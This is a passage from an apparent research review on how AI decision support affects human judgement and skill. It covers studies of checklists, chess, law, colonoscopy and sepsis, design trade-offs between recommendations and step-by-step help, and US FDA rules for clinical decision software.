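Without AI, each step up a four-level scale of negotiating experience was associated with 2.6 more points of coverage. With AI, experience no longer predicted coverage, and experienced negotiators who used the chat did not request a wider range of analysis than beginners. But nearly half of the participants had no negotiating experience, and the researchers did not seek out professionals. A humanitarian negotiator might gain little from seeing the scaffold's headings because they already know them, or might make better use of what appears under them.

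An earlier study, *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2024), used real case files. Participants analysed one case with ChatGPT and then another with a scaffolded tool. The researchers fixed the order because using the scaffold first might have taught participants to break the task into steps. This was sensible, but practice could therefore explain any improvement with the scaffold.

### Effort, ownership and checking

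None of the AI versions made preparation feel easier than working without AI. The step-by-step scaffold felt less demanding than the prefilled one (6.17 against 6.55), a statistically significant difference. Ma and colleagues suggest that the finished analysis gave people more to read at once, while a conversation let them take in the material gradually.

People felt less ownership of their preparation with AI than without it, and less with the scaffolds than with chat. Yet all four groups felt equally in control of the process. Choosing what the AI should analyse evidently did not make the analysis feel like their own work. Feedback on a written rationale might preserve more ownership, because the person writes the plan, but this experiment did not test that.

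Participants rarely questioned the AI. Only 72 of their 2,992 messages asked it to check, correct or support a claim, and these came from 11% of the people who used the assistant. This count excludes any checking people may have done by opening the cited passages.

### The blind spot for omitted items

The ninth question was about risks that could prevent the proposed deal from working. The scaffold had no heading for these risks, and it did not measurably improve people's coverage of them. The researchers think the omission may have caused this. But six of the eight topics that the scaffold did include also showed no significant gain over chat. Reading the question also reminded everyone to think about risks, which would hide any tendency to forget them.

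Older experiments provide clearer evidence that people overlook what a checklist omits. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group of students saw six kinds of fault and other groups saw only three of the six, but every diagram also included "all other problems" (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980). Everyone estimated how many of 100 failures belonged in each category.

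Students who saw all six kinds of fault put 7.8% of failures under "other". In one of the shortened diagrams, "other" also had to cover the starting system, the ignition and mischief, so it should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Students had in effect reassigned roughly 30 of every 100 failures to the causes still on the page. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged a starting failure less likely overall.

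The instructions had warned that the categories were probably incomplete, so a note saying "this list may be incomplete" is unlikely to solve the problem. Expertise may not solve it either, since professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

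Headings can also distort judgement even when they leave nothing out. When the researchers split one kind of fault into two branches, people considered it more important. Runways might therefore get more weight in a scaffold with separate headings for "runway length" and "runway surface" than in one with a single runway heading.

A rigid procedure can make users more likely to miss problems it doesn't cover. *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes* (Seow, 2011) compared two computerised aids, one of which controlled the user's process more strictly. People with the more restrictive aid were worse at identifying problems that it did not prompt them to consider. This is a reason to let users leave the procedure and work in their own order.

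Designers can also let users add headings. Ma and colleagues give the example of DISCERN, a tool in which managers build and revise the list of objectives for a workplace decision. But people can add a missing item only if they notice it is missing. In the Hamburg emergency, a pilot who had not thought of traffic would not have added a heading for it.

### Checklists and scaffolds in law and medicine

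Lawyers and clinicians often follow set procedures, which designers can turn into scaffolds. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scaffold for cases in which a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant does not respond. Before ruling for the company, the court must check its paperwork. Legal staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each case and have more than a dozen requirements to check. The researchers audited 188 approved cases and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment.

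In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases using the same checklist of legal requirements. For one group, the AI had already marked each item "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the relevant passages. This group judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the group without AI (a difference of 5.3 points before rounding). The AI group also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Students in this group caught most of the AI's errors, but they sometimes accepted a wrong answer on an item that unaided students had judged correctly.

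A prefilled checklist clearly beat an empty one, but the prefilled negotiation scaffold did little better than chat. One likely reason is that a single quotation can confirm the date of a last payment but not an account of the commander's motives. Students generally saved the most time when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact.

The empty checklist may also have helped. Unaided students rejected 8 of the 11 cases with the most serious defects, whereas the court had rejected none of the six such cases in a random sample of 92. Worledge and colleagues note that the court's standard procedure has no explicit checklist like theirs. But the students also had up to ten minutes per case, so the experiment cannot show how much the checklist contributed.

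A second trial with law students, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, compared a specialised legal tool, a general reasoning model and no AI. According to the University of Michigan's Law Quadrangle (2025), students produced better work with AI on four of six tasks. The specialised tool's main feature was retrieving legal sources, so the trial did not test a scaffold.

Interviews and other studies suggest that lawyers would welcome help with individual steps. In *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025), a study of precedent search in China, legal practitioners wanted AI to assist their existing workflow instead of automating it. *LawFlow* (2025) found that legal professionals would rather have AI suggest alternatives and identify blind spots than carry out a complex task from start to finish. These findings describe preferences and don't show that such help improves legal work.

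*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of the prefilled approach. An AI system interviews the patient and drafts a structured note, which a physician reviews and edits. In interviews, physicians said they often edited the assessment and treatment plan for clarity and would always check certain warning signs themselves.

Junior and senior clinicians may use the same structure differently. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), junior clinicians used the AI's overview as a starting point, while senior ones spent extra time verifying and criticising it. Perceived workload fell by about six points on a 100-point scale in both groups. The reduction was statistically significant only for the juniors, but the groups had just seven and nine members, so the study does not show that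 juniors benefited more.

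## Effects on later decisions made without the AI

Suppose the tablet recommends that the pilot over the Atlantic divert to Casablanca, and the runway there closes 20 minutes later. A pilot who compared the airports already has a second choice in mind, while one who simply accepted the recommendation has to start again with less fuel and less time. Both made the same first decision, so a study that measured only that decision would find no difference between them.

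People often have to make the next decision without AI advice, because the system is down, does not cover the case or belongs to a previous employer. AI support can make these later decisions worse in three ways, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Effect | What happens | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption within a task | Help with one step leaves the person less prepared for the next | Later steps of the same task, with and without the earlier help |
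| Failure to learn | Practice with the AI builds less skill than practice without it | Unaided tests after each kind of practice |
| Loss of an existing skill | People become worse than they were before they used the AI | Unaided performance before and after, alongside people who never used the AI |

### Weaker moves after a good one

Chess is convenient for studying disruption because every move affects the next and a computer can grade them all. In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani studied about 300 amateur and professional players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. The players played some full games with an AI that showed them the best move at certain critical moments, some with an AI that only warned them that the moment was critical, and some with no help.

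In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the researchers report that players who saw the best move usually played it, and quickly. But on the following moves, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. Warnings improved the critical move less, but players who received them also played better on the moves that followed.

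Players did better with either kind of help than with none, so the later mistakes do not seem to have cancelled out the benefit of seeing the best move. Whether a warning is better overall depends partly on how long the player then continues alone. Suppose that showing the move reduces a player's error by 1 pawn, the unit chess programs use to measure mistakes, but increases it by 0.1 on each later move, while a warning reduces error by 0.6 at first and by 0.05 on each later move. After two later moves, the total reduction would be 0.8 pawns from showing the move and 0.7 from the warning, but after five it would be 0.5 and 0.85.

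Being warned that a strong move existed gave expert players more than 70%, though not all, of the benefit of seeing the move itself. Less experienced players benefited less from warnings, presumably because they were less able to find the move.

One likely reason for the weaker play is that players who saw the answer stopped thinking ahead. "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating," one said. Another is that the best move can lead to a position the player does not know how to handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, studied this second possibility. A chess engine picks the move that is best if the player continues perfectly. They instead looked for

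best move for this player = the move a with the highest Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the average result if the player makes move a in position s and then continues as players of that strength usually do. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Suppose the engine's move wins by force, but a club player finds the difficult follow-up only half the time and otherwise loses. Its value to that player is 0.5. A simpler move that leads to six wins and four draws in ten games is worth 0.8. To estimate these values, the researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games.

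The researchers then had 20 players finish 600 games against a computer. Each game began just after a move the researchers had chosen, so any difference in results had to come from the position the move led to, not from how much the players had thought about it. Players rated below 2000, which includes most club players, won significantly more often after the model's move than after the engine's. The difference was more than 35 percentage points among the weakest players and disappeared among the strongest.

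The researchers had picked positions where they expected a difference of at least 20 points. In simulations of 500,000 randomly chosen positions, the model's move was only slightly over two points better for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points better for those rated 2400. Hard-to-handle positions therefore probably explain only part of the uncharted waters effect, though critical moments may be an exception. The simulations also showed that the engine's moves were better when the AI intervened often enough, since a demanding recommendation does less harm if the AI also helps with later moves.

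Disruption can also mean that people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI, people did worse on their own and were less persistent, particularly if they had used the AI to get direct answers. They are unlikely to have lost skills in such a short time. They may have become used to quick answers, or missed the warm-up that others got from working alone. People probably chose for themselves how to use the AI, which would make the evidence for the link with direct answers weaker than the evidence for the main result.

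### Learning while deciding

People often learn something from advice even when they only wanted help with a decision. Researchers call this incidental learning. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether it happens with AI advice. Participants in three experiments made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI:

| Help | Better decisions with the help? | Learning? |
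|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before deciding | Yes | No |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | Yes | No |
| Explanation only | Yes | Yes |

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who saw only an explanation had to think about it to reach an answer. People who are also given a recommendation can answer without reading the explanation. In the second row, making people answer first was not enough for them to learn from what they saw afterwards, which weakens the case for cognitive forcing.

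However, a system can teach people without withholding its recommendation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts what the person is likely to choose and explains why its recommendation differs. The pilot might read that Faro looks attractive because of its weather, but that the ten extra minutes matter more for a heart attack. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved unaided decisions more than ordinary explanations did, and decisions made with the AI were no less accurate. The method depends on predicting people's choices well, because a pilot who was never considering Faro would learn little from reading why it is wrong.

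### A button that reveals the answer

Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani tested learning over a longer period in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the participants were 216 chess club members with at least a year of training, about half aged 18 or younger. They trained for 12 weeks on an app alongside their usual coaching.

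According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, every student played against a computer opponent of suitable strength and received an alert when an important opportunity arose. After the student moved, the app either confirmed that the move was best or showed the better move and explained it. A randomly chosen half of the students also had a button they could press to see the best move before they played.

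Students without the button improved by 64%, and those with it by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that follow-up tests weeks later still showed a difference. The students with the button learned less than they could have, but they did not lose skill.

Less practice explains some of the difference. According to *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis's account in INSEAD Knowledge, students with the button completed 24% fewer training games, and many felt that using it made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, 24% fewer games would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%. The remaining 19 points of the difference would come from learning less in each game.

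Asking for help did harm mainly in positions that were difficult for the student but within reach, and made little difference in very easy or nearly impossible ones. This fits the idea that people learn most when they struggle with something they can just about do, but the students chose which positions to ask about.

When advice is given only on request, people can think first, but these students did so less and less. They pressed the button for advice about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth, although they knew this was bad for their learning. The button reduced learning no less for stronger players than for beginners. The reduction was smaller for students who had spent more time on chess before the study, but they still learned less with the button than without it.

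The students without the button played worse at first during training, when the others could look up the best move, but they eventually caught up. A coach who judged the two versions by the first few weeks of games would have picked the version with the button, which taught students less.

The experiment compared alerts with alerts plus a button, and no group trained without the app, so it is good evidence against making answers available on request but does not show that alerts teach more than ordinary practice. The alerts also came with feedback after every important move, which may have taught students more than the alerts did.

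### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments have given mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with or without access to AI help, then alone again. Some had to pay more for the help than others. Between the first and last rounds, the average reward rate rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive AI and 1.32 for those with cheap AI. This pattern is consistent with easy access to help reducing learning, but the evidence is weak. Even on a one-sided test, the difference between cheap AI and no AI has a p-value of just under 0.10.

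*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments in which researchers randomly gave some people access to an AI and let them decide how to use it:

| Experiment | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, 117 people writing essays | Better essays, no detectable difference in knowledge gained |
| Shen and Tamkin, software engineers learning a new programming library | 17% lower scores on a later quiz, no significant time saved |
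| Contractor and Reyes, 211 people in a supervised study | Unaided test scores 0.27 standard deviations higher, most of the gain still there after a week |

In the last two studies, people who used the AI to understand the material kept or gained skill, while those who had it do the work did worse. Contractor and Reyes found that people who used the AI to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. More motivated people may be more likely to ask for explanations, so these comparisons do not prove that asking for them caused the better results. The chess training experiment provides firmer evidence because access to the answers was random.

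Expertise may affect how much people learn from finished work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which AI improved patent lawyers' drafting. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. Senior lawyers may know enough to see why a draft is good and remember it, while juniors may only see that it is finished. The juniors did not clearly fall behind, however, so the experiment shows no definite harm to them. The paper also reports that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by only about 11 points a year.

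These studies mostly measured learning over hours or weeks. Short trials such as BIT's, which found no carry-over, can easily miss it.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of existing skill

To show that AI has eroded a skill, researchers need to study people who already had that skill. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. Computer-aided detection marks possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. This is process-oriented support, like the marked regions that pathologists use, but the software does part of the searching, so doctors might become worse at searching.

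AI support can improve decisions while people are using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which computer-aided detection raised the share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it for some colonoscopies but not others. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

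The study was observational, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes such evidence as a signal that needs further testing. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may still have had the ability to find adenomas. They were switching between working with and without the AI, and may have searched less carefully out of habit when it was off, which would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

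*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
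| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI significantly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Adjusting for which doctors did the colonoscopies in each phase almost eliminated the less experienced doctors' apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3%.

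This is reassuring but not conclusive. The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval narrowly excludes a decline as large as the Polish one among these doctors, but it is consistent with a fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%.

The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they used it, so they may never have depended on it. The trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed doctors becoming less careful about them, even though small adenomas accounted for much of the benefit in the randomised trial.

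The less experienced doctors stayed at the same level, which might mean they failed to learn. Their colonoscopies without AI at the end took place, on average, 17 months after those at the start, and doctors at this stage might be expected to improve in that time. There was no group that never used AI, so it is impossible to tell whether they would have improved without it. Three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so the result depends mainly on the other four.

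In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally. They concluded that AI in early training improved the quality of later colonoscopies. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could have produced that result.

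## Choosing and designing support for a particular decision

The best form of support depends on how often the AI is right, how easily people can check it and, as the chess and colonoscopy studies suggest, how often they will have to work without it. These factors differ from one step of a decision to the next, so designers need to assess them for each step of a diagnosis or flight diversion, rather than for the decision as a whole.

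### From the steps of a decision to a design

Zhang and Reicherts advise designers to find the main difficulty people have with a task and aim the support at it. A designer following this advice would list the steps of the decision, find those where experts lose time, disagree or make mistakes, and choose a form of help for each of those steps. The designer would consider whether to add a recommendation only after doing this.

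Asking experts to describe their work is not enough to produce the list. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes nurses in intensive care units for newborns who could recognise a life-threatening infection before the blood results arrived but could not explain how. Researchers went through individual incidents with them and identified the signs they used, some of which were the opposite of those in adults. A designer who relied on the nurses' explanations, or on a textbook about adults, would have left these signs out.

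People can find a decision hard even when they have enough information. Stock investors, for example, struggle to keep to their own strategy when the market moves. Reicherts and two colleagues therefore built a chatbot that questioned investors about a planned trade. The questions led investors to consider points they had neglected, but the chatbot followed fixed rules and some of its questions were irrelevant.

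Sokol and colleagues argue that designers should choose the degree of automation separately for each activity. When a problem is structured, meaning it has a single best answer, software can supply that answer. For example, it can calculate how much fuel a flight to Faro needs. Choosing between Faro and Casablanca is a semi-structured problem. It has several workable answers, and ranking them depends partly on the judgement of the person responsible, so a comparison of the options suits it better than a single answer.

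If the designer does add a recommendation, Zhang and Reicherts suggest showing it when the person has a rough idea but is still working out its pros and cons. This suggestion comes largely from their study of investment assistants, which did not compare the same kind of advice given at different times.

The designer also needs to plan for wrong outputs. When Zhang and colleagues interviewed pilots about AI in the cockpit, the pilots worried less about transparency than about the AI becoming a burden when they were already busy. In a follow-up study, pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly but also rejected reviewing every recommendation. Errors therefore have to be easy to spot and dismiss during normal work.

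This method starts from the way people work now, so it can lead to a polished aid for one step when software could do several steps better than the expert does. Developers should therefore include a plain recommendation among the designs they test.

### A worked case: suspected sepsis in a child

A two-year-old girl who comes to hospital with a fever may have sepsis. Doctors diagnose sepsis in a child who has a suspected or confirmed infection and scores at least two on the Phoenix Sepsis Score, which measures organ failure. Sokol and colleagues compare waiting for organ damage to diagnosing cancer only after it has spread. Doctors therefore often give antibiotics on suspicion, and by some estimates more than 98% of treated newborns receive them unnecessarily or for too long. A useful system has to reduce delay without adding to this overtreatment.

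The table shows one possible design. It is hypothetical, and nobody has tested it.

| Step | Main difficulty | Support | Does the AI give an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the child is getting worse | Her direction matters more than any single reading | Trends compared with normal values for her age | Only an alarm for signs of shock |
| Choose tests | Results take time, and some would change nothing | Missing tests ranked by their chance of changing the treatment | Yes, about the test |
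| Explain the symptoms | Doctors may settle too early on one cause | Evidence for and against the doctor's idea and at least one other | No |
| Calculate the Phoenix score | Little, once the results are in | Automatic calculation, with the inputs visible | Yes |
| Start antibiotics or wait | Delay and overtreatment can both do harm | Comparison with the doctor's provisional plan | After the doctor has a plan |
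| Continue or stop antibiotics | Treatment can go on longer than necessary | A reminder with new results and the original reasons for treatment | Yes, with reasons |

The girl's heart rate rises from 140 to 165 over two hours, although her fever has come down. The screen marks this combination. A model that used only the latest reading could give her the same risk as a recovering child whose heart rate had fallen to 165.

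The doctor thinks the patient has a virus and enters that diagnosis. The program lists her runny nose and her brother's recent cold as evidence for a virus, and her rising heart rate and cold hands as evidence against. It also shows the evidence for a bacterial infection. This gives the doctor a reason to reconsider without offering a competing diagnosis to accept or reject.

Suppose the doctor would give antibiotics if the risk of a serious bacterial infection were above 10%, and the current estimate is 15%. One available test would change the estimate to either 12% or 25%, so the doctor would give antibiotics whatever the result. Another would change it to either 4% or 40%. The program ranks the second test higher because it could spare the patient the antibiotics.

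The result points to a bacterial infection, and the doctor writes a plan to take blood for a culture and then start a penicillin. The program has already analysed the case without seeing the plan, to avoid echoing it, and shows only where its analysis differs from the plan. The girl's record mentions a penicillin allergy, which the doctor can check in seconds by looking at the record or asking her parents.

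If she had shown signs of shock, the program would have sounded an alarm and displayed an instruction to begin the hospital's emergency procedure. A direct instruction makes sense in that case because minutes matter and staff have already agreed on the response. The designer should reserve the alarm for patients with signs of shock, since clinicians came to ignore the Epic module after too many false and late alerts.

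Two days later the culture is negative and she is much better, so the program recommends considering whether to stop the antibiotics. It gives its reasons because cultures fail to detect sepsis in some patients, and doctors have no generally accepted definition of such cases.

Developers would need to test each of these aids separately and also test the whole system, because six displays that are each helpful could together take more attention than they save. They would also need data from children of different ages. Sokol and colleagues note that children fall into six physiologically distinct groups and that many findings about adult sepsis do not apply to children.

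### Conditions that favour each kind of support

| Condition | Favours a recommendation | Favours help with the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The AI is clearly better than the person at this kind of case | The two are about equal, or nobody has compared them |
| Ease of checking | A quick look can confirm the answer | Checking takes as long as deciding |
| Time | The person must act at once and could not have prepared | The person has time now or can prepare in advance |
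| Expertise | The person could not reach a good answer even with help | The person needs only a fact or a warning |
| Missing facts | The AI has all the important facts | The person knows things that the AI cannot see |
| Working alone | The AI will almost always be available | The person must often continue without it |

These conditions can conflict. For example, an AI may be very accurate but give answers that nobody can check quickly. Following it is then sensible on average, but the person's review adds little. The chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues found that, for most patients, it was best to let either the AI or the radiologist decide alone.

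Zhang and Reicherts report two studies in which people often relied on AI recommendations appropriately when decisions were easy, but far too much when they were hard. For hard decisions, help with the steps is a good response if it makes the case easier to understand. But if a case is hard for the person and easy for the AI, relying on the AI is reasonable.

A recommendation saves little time if the person checks it properly, so time pressure justifies one less often than it seems to. In the simulated medical emergency, the fastest pilots had received information throughout the flight and then a recommendation. People can be prepared in this way only for emergencies that can be anticipated. If two aircraft are about to collide, an instruction to climb or descend is more useful than a list of considerations.

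Weaker chess players gained less from warnings than experts did, so novices may need direct answers the most. But they also have the most to learn from working out the answers themselves. One solution is to give novices direct answers in urgent work and withhold them in practice sessions.

When designers know that a fact is missing, they can name it on the screen. Pilots who saw "Traffic at Hanover not checked" would have known what to ask about. A specific note may work better than the general warning in the fault-tree experiments, though those experiments did not test specific notes.

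### How accurate the AI must be

The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, in which evidence for every price lowered overreliance by 20.6 percentage points but raised under-reliance by 6.6, allows a rough estimate of when a recommendation becomes the better choice. If a is the AI's accuracy, the two kinds of support are equally good when

a × 6.6 = (1 − a) × 20.6

which gives a = 20.6 ÷ 27.2, or about 76%. The table applies the same rates to AIs of different accuracy.

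| AI accuracy | People with recommendations | People with evidence | Lead for recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% correct | 61% correct | −7.0 points |
| 76% | 69% correct | 69% correct | About 0 |
| 85% | 74% correct | 71% correct | 2.5 points |
| 95% | 79% correct | 74% correct | 5.2 points |

The calculation assumes that everyone who departs from the AI's wrong answer chooses the right one. With three price bands, some may have chosen another wrong answer, so the gain from evidence is at most 20.6 points. If only half of the additional people who departed from the AI's answer were correct, the gain would be 10.3 points and the break-even accuracy would fall to 61%. The estimate also has sampling error. If the true gain from recommendations were 3 points instead of 6.6, the break-even accuracy would be 87%.

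It also assumes that people behave the same way however accurate the AI is, which is probably false. People who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, which would make recommendations more harmful when the AI is wrong. But at 95% accuracy this could not reverse the result. The AI would be wrong in only 5% of cases, so even perfect protection against its errors could add at most 5 points overall, while the 6.6-point gain on the other cases adds 6.3. The result depends much more on whether that gain persists. People may accept a stronger model's evidence more readily, which would shrink the gain. If it fell to about 1 point, the two kinds of support would again be equal.

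This calculation also weights all errors equally. At 95% accuracy, evidence would be the better choice if following wrong advice were more than about six times as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

Better models move more decisions above the break-even point, but a model with high average accuracy can still be weak in some areas. A system that is right in 97% of common cases and 65% of rare ones could recommend answers for the common cases and show evidence for the rare ones, if it can distinguish between them.

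The benefit of evidence may also not carry over to other tasks. In another experiment, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people engaged only superficially with the points for and against, and their decisions did not improve. An AI that is at least 76% accurate would also outperform both groups in the table on its own. The calculation helps choose between two ways of supporting a person, but it does not show that a supported person does better than the AI alone.

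### Transparency that fits the user's purpose

An explanation is useful if it helps someone do their job. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers and accident investigators may need to know how the model works internally, while pilots need information they can use during the flight.

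Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who used AI at work and found that they wanted explanations for different reasons. Clinicians, who made the final decision, used explanations to check the AI's output. Bank staff had to tell customers about loan decisions that software had made, so they needed reasons and alternatives to pass on. People whose work the software directed, for instance by setting their shifts, wanted to inspect and challenge its patterns over time. These differences show why one standard explanation may not suit everyone, although five or six people in each field are too few to show how common each need is.

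Lee and colleagues also warn about jobs in which the AI has the authority but a worker has to answer for the result. A recommendation can create this situation even when following it is formally optional. If a hospital expects doctors to follow the AI and asks them to justify every exception, the doctors remain responsible but lose much of their freedom to decide.

Some steps need evidence of reliability more than an explanation. Sokol and colleagues point out that doctors safely use laboratory results and MRI scans without understanding the chemistry or physics, because manufacturers, regulators and technicians take responsibility for the equipment. The comparison holds for an AI only if someone keeps checking its accuracy, which can fall when a hospital changes its equipment or treats different patients. For the girl with a fever, the most useful details are often simple, such as when a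 nurse measured her heart rate and which result is still missing.

Letting people edit the criteria behind a recommendation suits decisions that depend on priorities. A pilot might give more weight to passengers' onward travel, but should not be able to change facts such as the length of a runway. Editing also lets people adjust the weights until their favourite option comes first. The screen could show the original ranking beside the new one, so that the pilot notices if Faro ranks first only when flying time is given very little weight.

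Experts and trainees need different amounts of detail. "Heart rate rising while fever falls" may be enough for an experienced children's doctor, while a trainee may need to know why it matters. In practice cases, trainees should interpret the signs before they see the explanation. Letting them choose when to see it is risky, because the chess students who had a button for the best move used it more and more. Job titles are an imperfect guide to how much detail someone needs, since a senior doctor may never have seen a particular rare disease.

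### An evaluation plan

Developers should compare four groups: people with no AI, people given recommendations, people given help with the steps of the decision, and people given both. The same model should supply the information to the three groups that use AI. Otherwise, differences in the model's accuracy can be mistaken for effects of the format, as in the trial that gave radiologists different kinds of explanation from GPT-4.

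The AI should make errors about as often as it would in real use, but this requires a large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in overreliance as big as the one in the house-price experiment, researchers need about 80 decisions per group on cases the AI gets wrong. If the AI errs 5% of the time, that means about 1,600 decisions per group, or 40 clinicians with 40 cases each. The real number would be higher because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

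A cheaper approach is to include more errors and then adjust the result:

accuracy in use = a × accuracy when the AI is right + (1 − a) × accuracy when it is wrong

Here a is the AI's accuracy in real use. Participants who see many errors may become unusually suspicious of the AI, and the formula cannot correct for that. Researchers could show another group errors at the realistic rate and check whether it behaves differently from the others.

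The errors should be the kinds the AI actually makes. For the sepsis system, these would include false alarms, misleading evidence, useless tests and, above all, dangerous changes that are not marked on the screen. A study that counts only wrong recommendations would miss harm from false reassurance. Researchers should report missed infections and unnecessary treatment separately, and decide beforehand how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics would be as bad as one missed infection.

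They should measure all the time people spend, including preparation and responses to false alarms, and repeat the test over several weeks. Zhang and Reicherts report that overreliance on recommendations grew with repeated use, even when people had only short sessions spread over a longer period. A test lasting a single afternoon may therefore make recommendations look safer than they are.

To measure how the AI affects later skill, researchers should test people without it before the study and some weeks afterwards, and compare them with people who never had it. They can also switch the AI off partway through a case. A doctor might have its help in deciding whether to start antibiotics, then lose it just before the patient reacts to the drug. This would show whether the doctor understood the case well enough to continue alone.

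A trial with real patients should follow, because the Kenyan trials showed that better decisions on paper do not guarantee better health. Its main measures might be how soon children with bacterial infections receive antibiotics and how many days of antibiotics other children receive.

### American rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision support from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a slide presentation on the agency's current guidance, lists four criteria that the software must meet:

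- it does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines
- it supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- it lets them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software

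The FDA's reading of the third criterion is close to the distinction between process-oriented and outcome-oriented support. Software that lists options meets the criterion, even if it ranks them by priority, but software that gives a specific diagnosis or instructs the user to give a particular treatment does not.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this rule in practice. It does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency has chosen not to regulate such software, and it can withdraw that choice. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency has not said that a single answer meets the third criterion. The new guidance also drops a 2022 statement that risk scores for a specific disease fail that criterion.

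The exception is awkward to apply because the doctor may be trying to find out whether only one option is appropriate. A program that wrongly rules out every other diagnosis will also present a single answer.

Whether a program can qualify for the exception also depends on urgency. One that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary medical information can qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours cannot. The FDA reasons that people rely too much on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider other information. The agency therefore wants to oversee software that gives recommendations in emergencies, though such recommendations may still be appropriate.

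The legal line differs from the design distinction in other ways. Software that highlights suspicious tissue for a pathologist is a device because it analyses images, even though it leaves the diagnosis to the pathologist. A ranked list of diagnoses can meet the third criterion, but when the first diagnosis on such a list from GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it most of the time.

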